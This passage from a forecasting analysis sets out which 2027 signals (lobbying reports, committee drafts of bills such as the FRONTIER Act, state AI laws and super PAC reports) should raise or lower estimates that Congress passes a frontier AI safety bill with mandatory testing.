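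The number of bills introduced is much weaker evidence. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that dozens of AI bills already existed in September 2026, and AsiaOne reports that Democrats plan many more. If many new bills were 90 percent likely with constrained lobbying and 80 percent likely without it, seeing them would raise the chance of constraint only to 27 percent, and the estimate would still be about 11 percent.

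| When in 2027 | What to check | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, April 20, July 20 and October 20 | Companies' quarterly lobbying reports | Companies that publicly back testing report lobbying on the bill | Only known opponents report lobbying on it |
| January to June | Committee drafts | Testing is mandatory and starts within a year | Testing is voluntary, covers fewer companies or starts after 2028 |
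| January to October | State sessions | More states require audits or restrict releases | States copy weaker laws, or sponsors drop strict provisions |
| July 31 | Midyear super PAC reports | Industry donors hold back, or safety donors support sponsors of strict bills | Industry groups raise large sums and threaten those sponsors |

### Lobbying reports and committee drafts

A rise in total lobbying spending should barely change the estimate. Companies spend more when they take a bill seriously, so a rise suggests that a vote is more likely but that the strictest provision is less likely to survive. If the chance of a vote rose from 0.6 to 0.7 and the provision's chance of surviving fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the result for strong lobbying would still be about 7 percent. Which companies list the bill is more informative, though the forecaster will need their public statements to learn which side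 they are on.

Committee drafts deserve more weight because the forecaster can read what changed. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 is a useful baseline. AsiaOne reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models against safety standards and to clarify when companies are liable. If her next draft made a model's release depend on passing an evaluation, it would go far beyond the July text, and the forecaster should raise the third number. If it let companies choose the standards, the forecaster should lower that number, even if the word "independent" stayed in the title.

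A forecaster should also watch how party leaders use their limited time. Senator Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate's new majority, said that protecting consumers from data centers' energy costs is a priority. If energy bills got votes by the summer while frontier safety bills stayed in committee, the forecaster should lower her estimate of the chance that a safety bill gets a vote. Hearings with company executives would be weaker evidence, because members can question executives under oath without agreeing on a law.

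### State sessions and early money for 2028

New state laws can make a federal one more likely. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that federal regulation has the best chance when supporters can compromise with an industry that fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. It also finds that Congress usually doesn't preempt state law without replacing it with a federal rule. A federal law seems most likely to pass after state laws begin to conflict but before they become deeply entrenched.

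States were regulating AI more in June 2026 despite President Trump's warning not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Bracy expects Democratic wins in governors' races to bring more oversight. If several states passed strict laws in 2027, a forecaster should raise the second number, for a federal bill becoming law. She should be slower to raise the third, since companies might support a federal law because it was weaker than the state laws it would replace.

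The midyear super PAC reports will show how much each side has raised for 2028, but how bill sponsors react to the money matters more. Suppose an industry group announces a campaign against a committee member who supports mandatory testing. If she then accepts a voluntary version, the forecaster should lower both the third number and the chance of constraint. The forecaster should raise both if she keeps the requirement and colleagues from competitive districts still join her.
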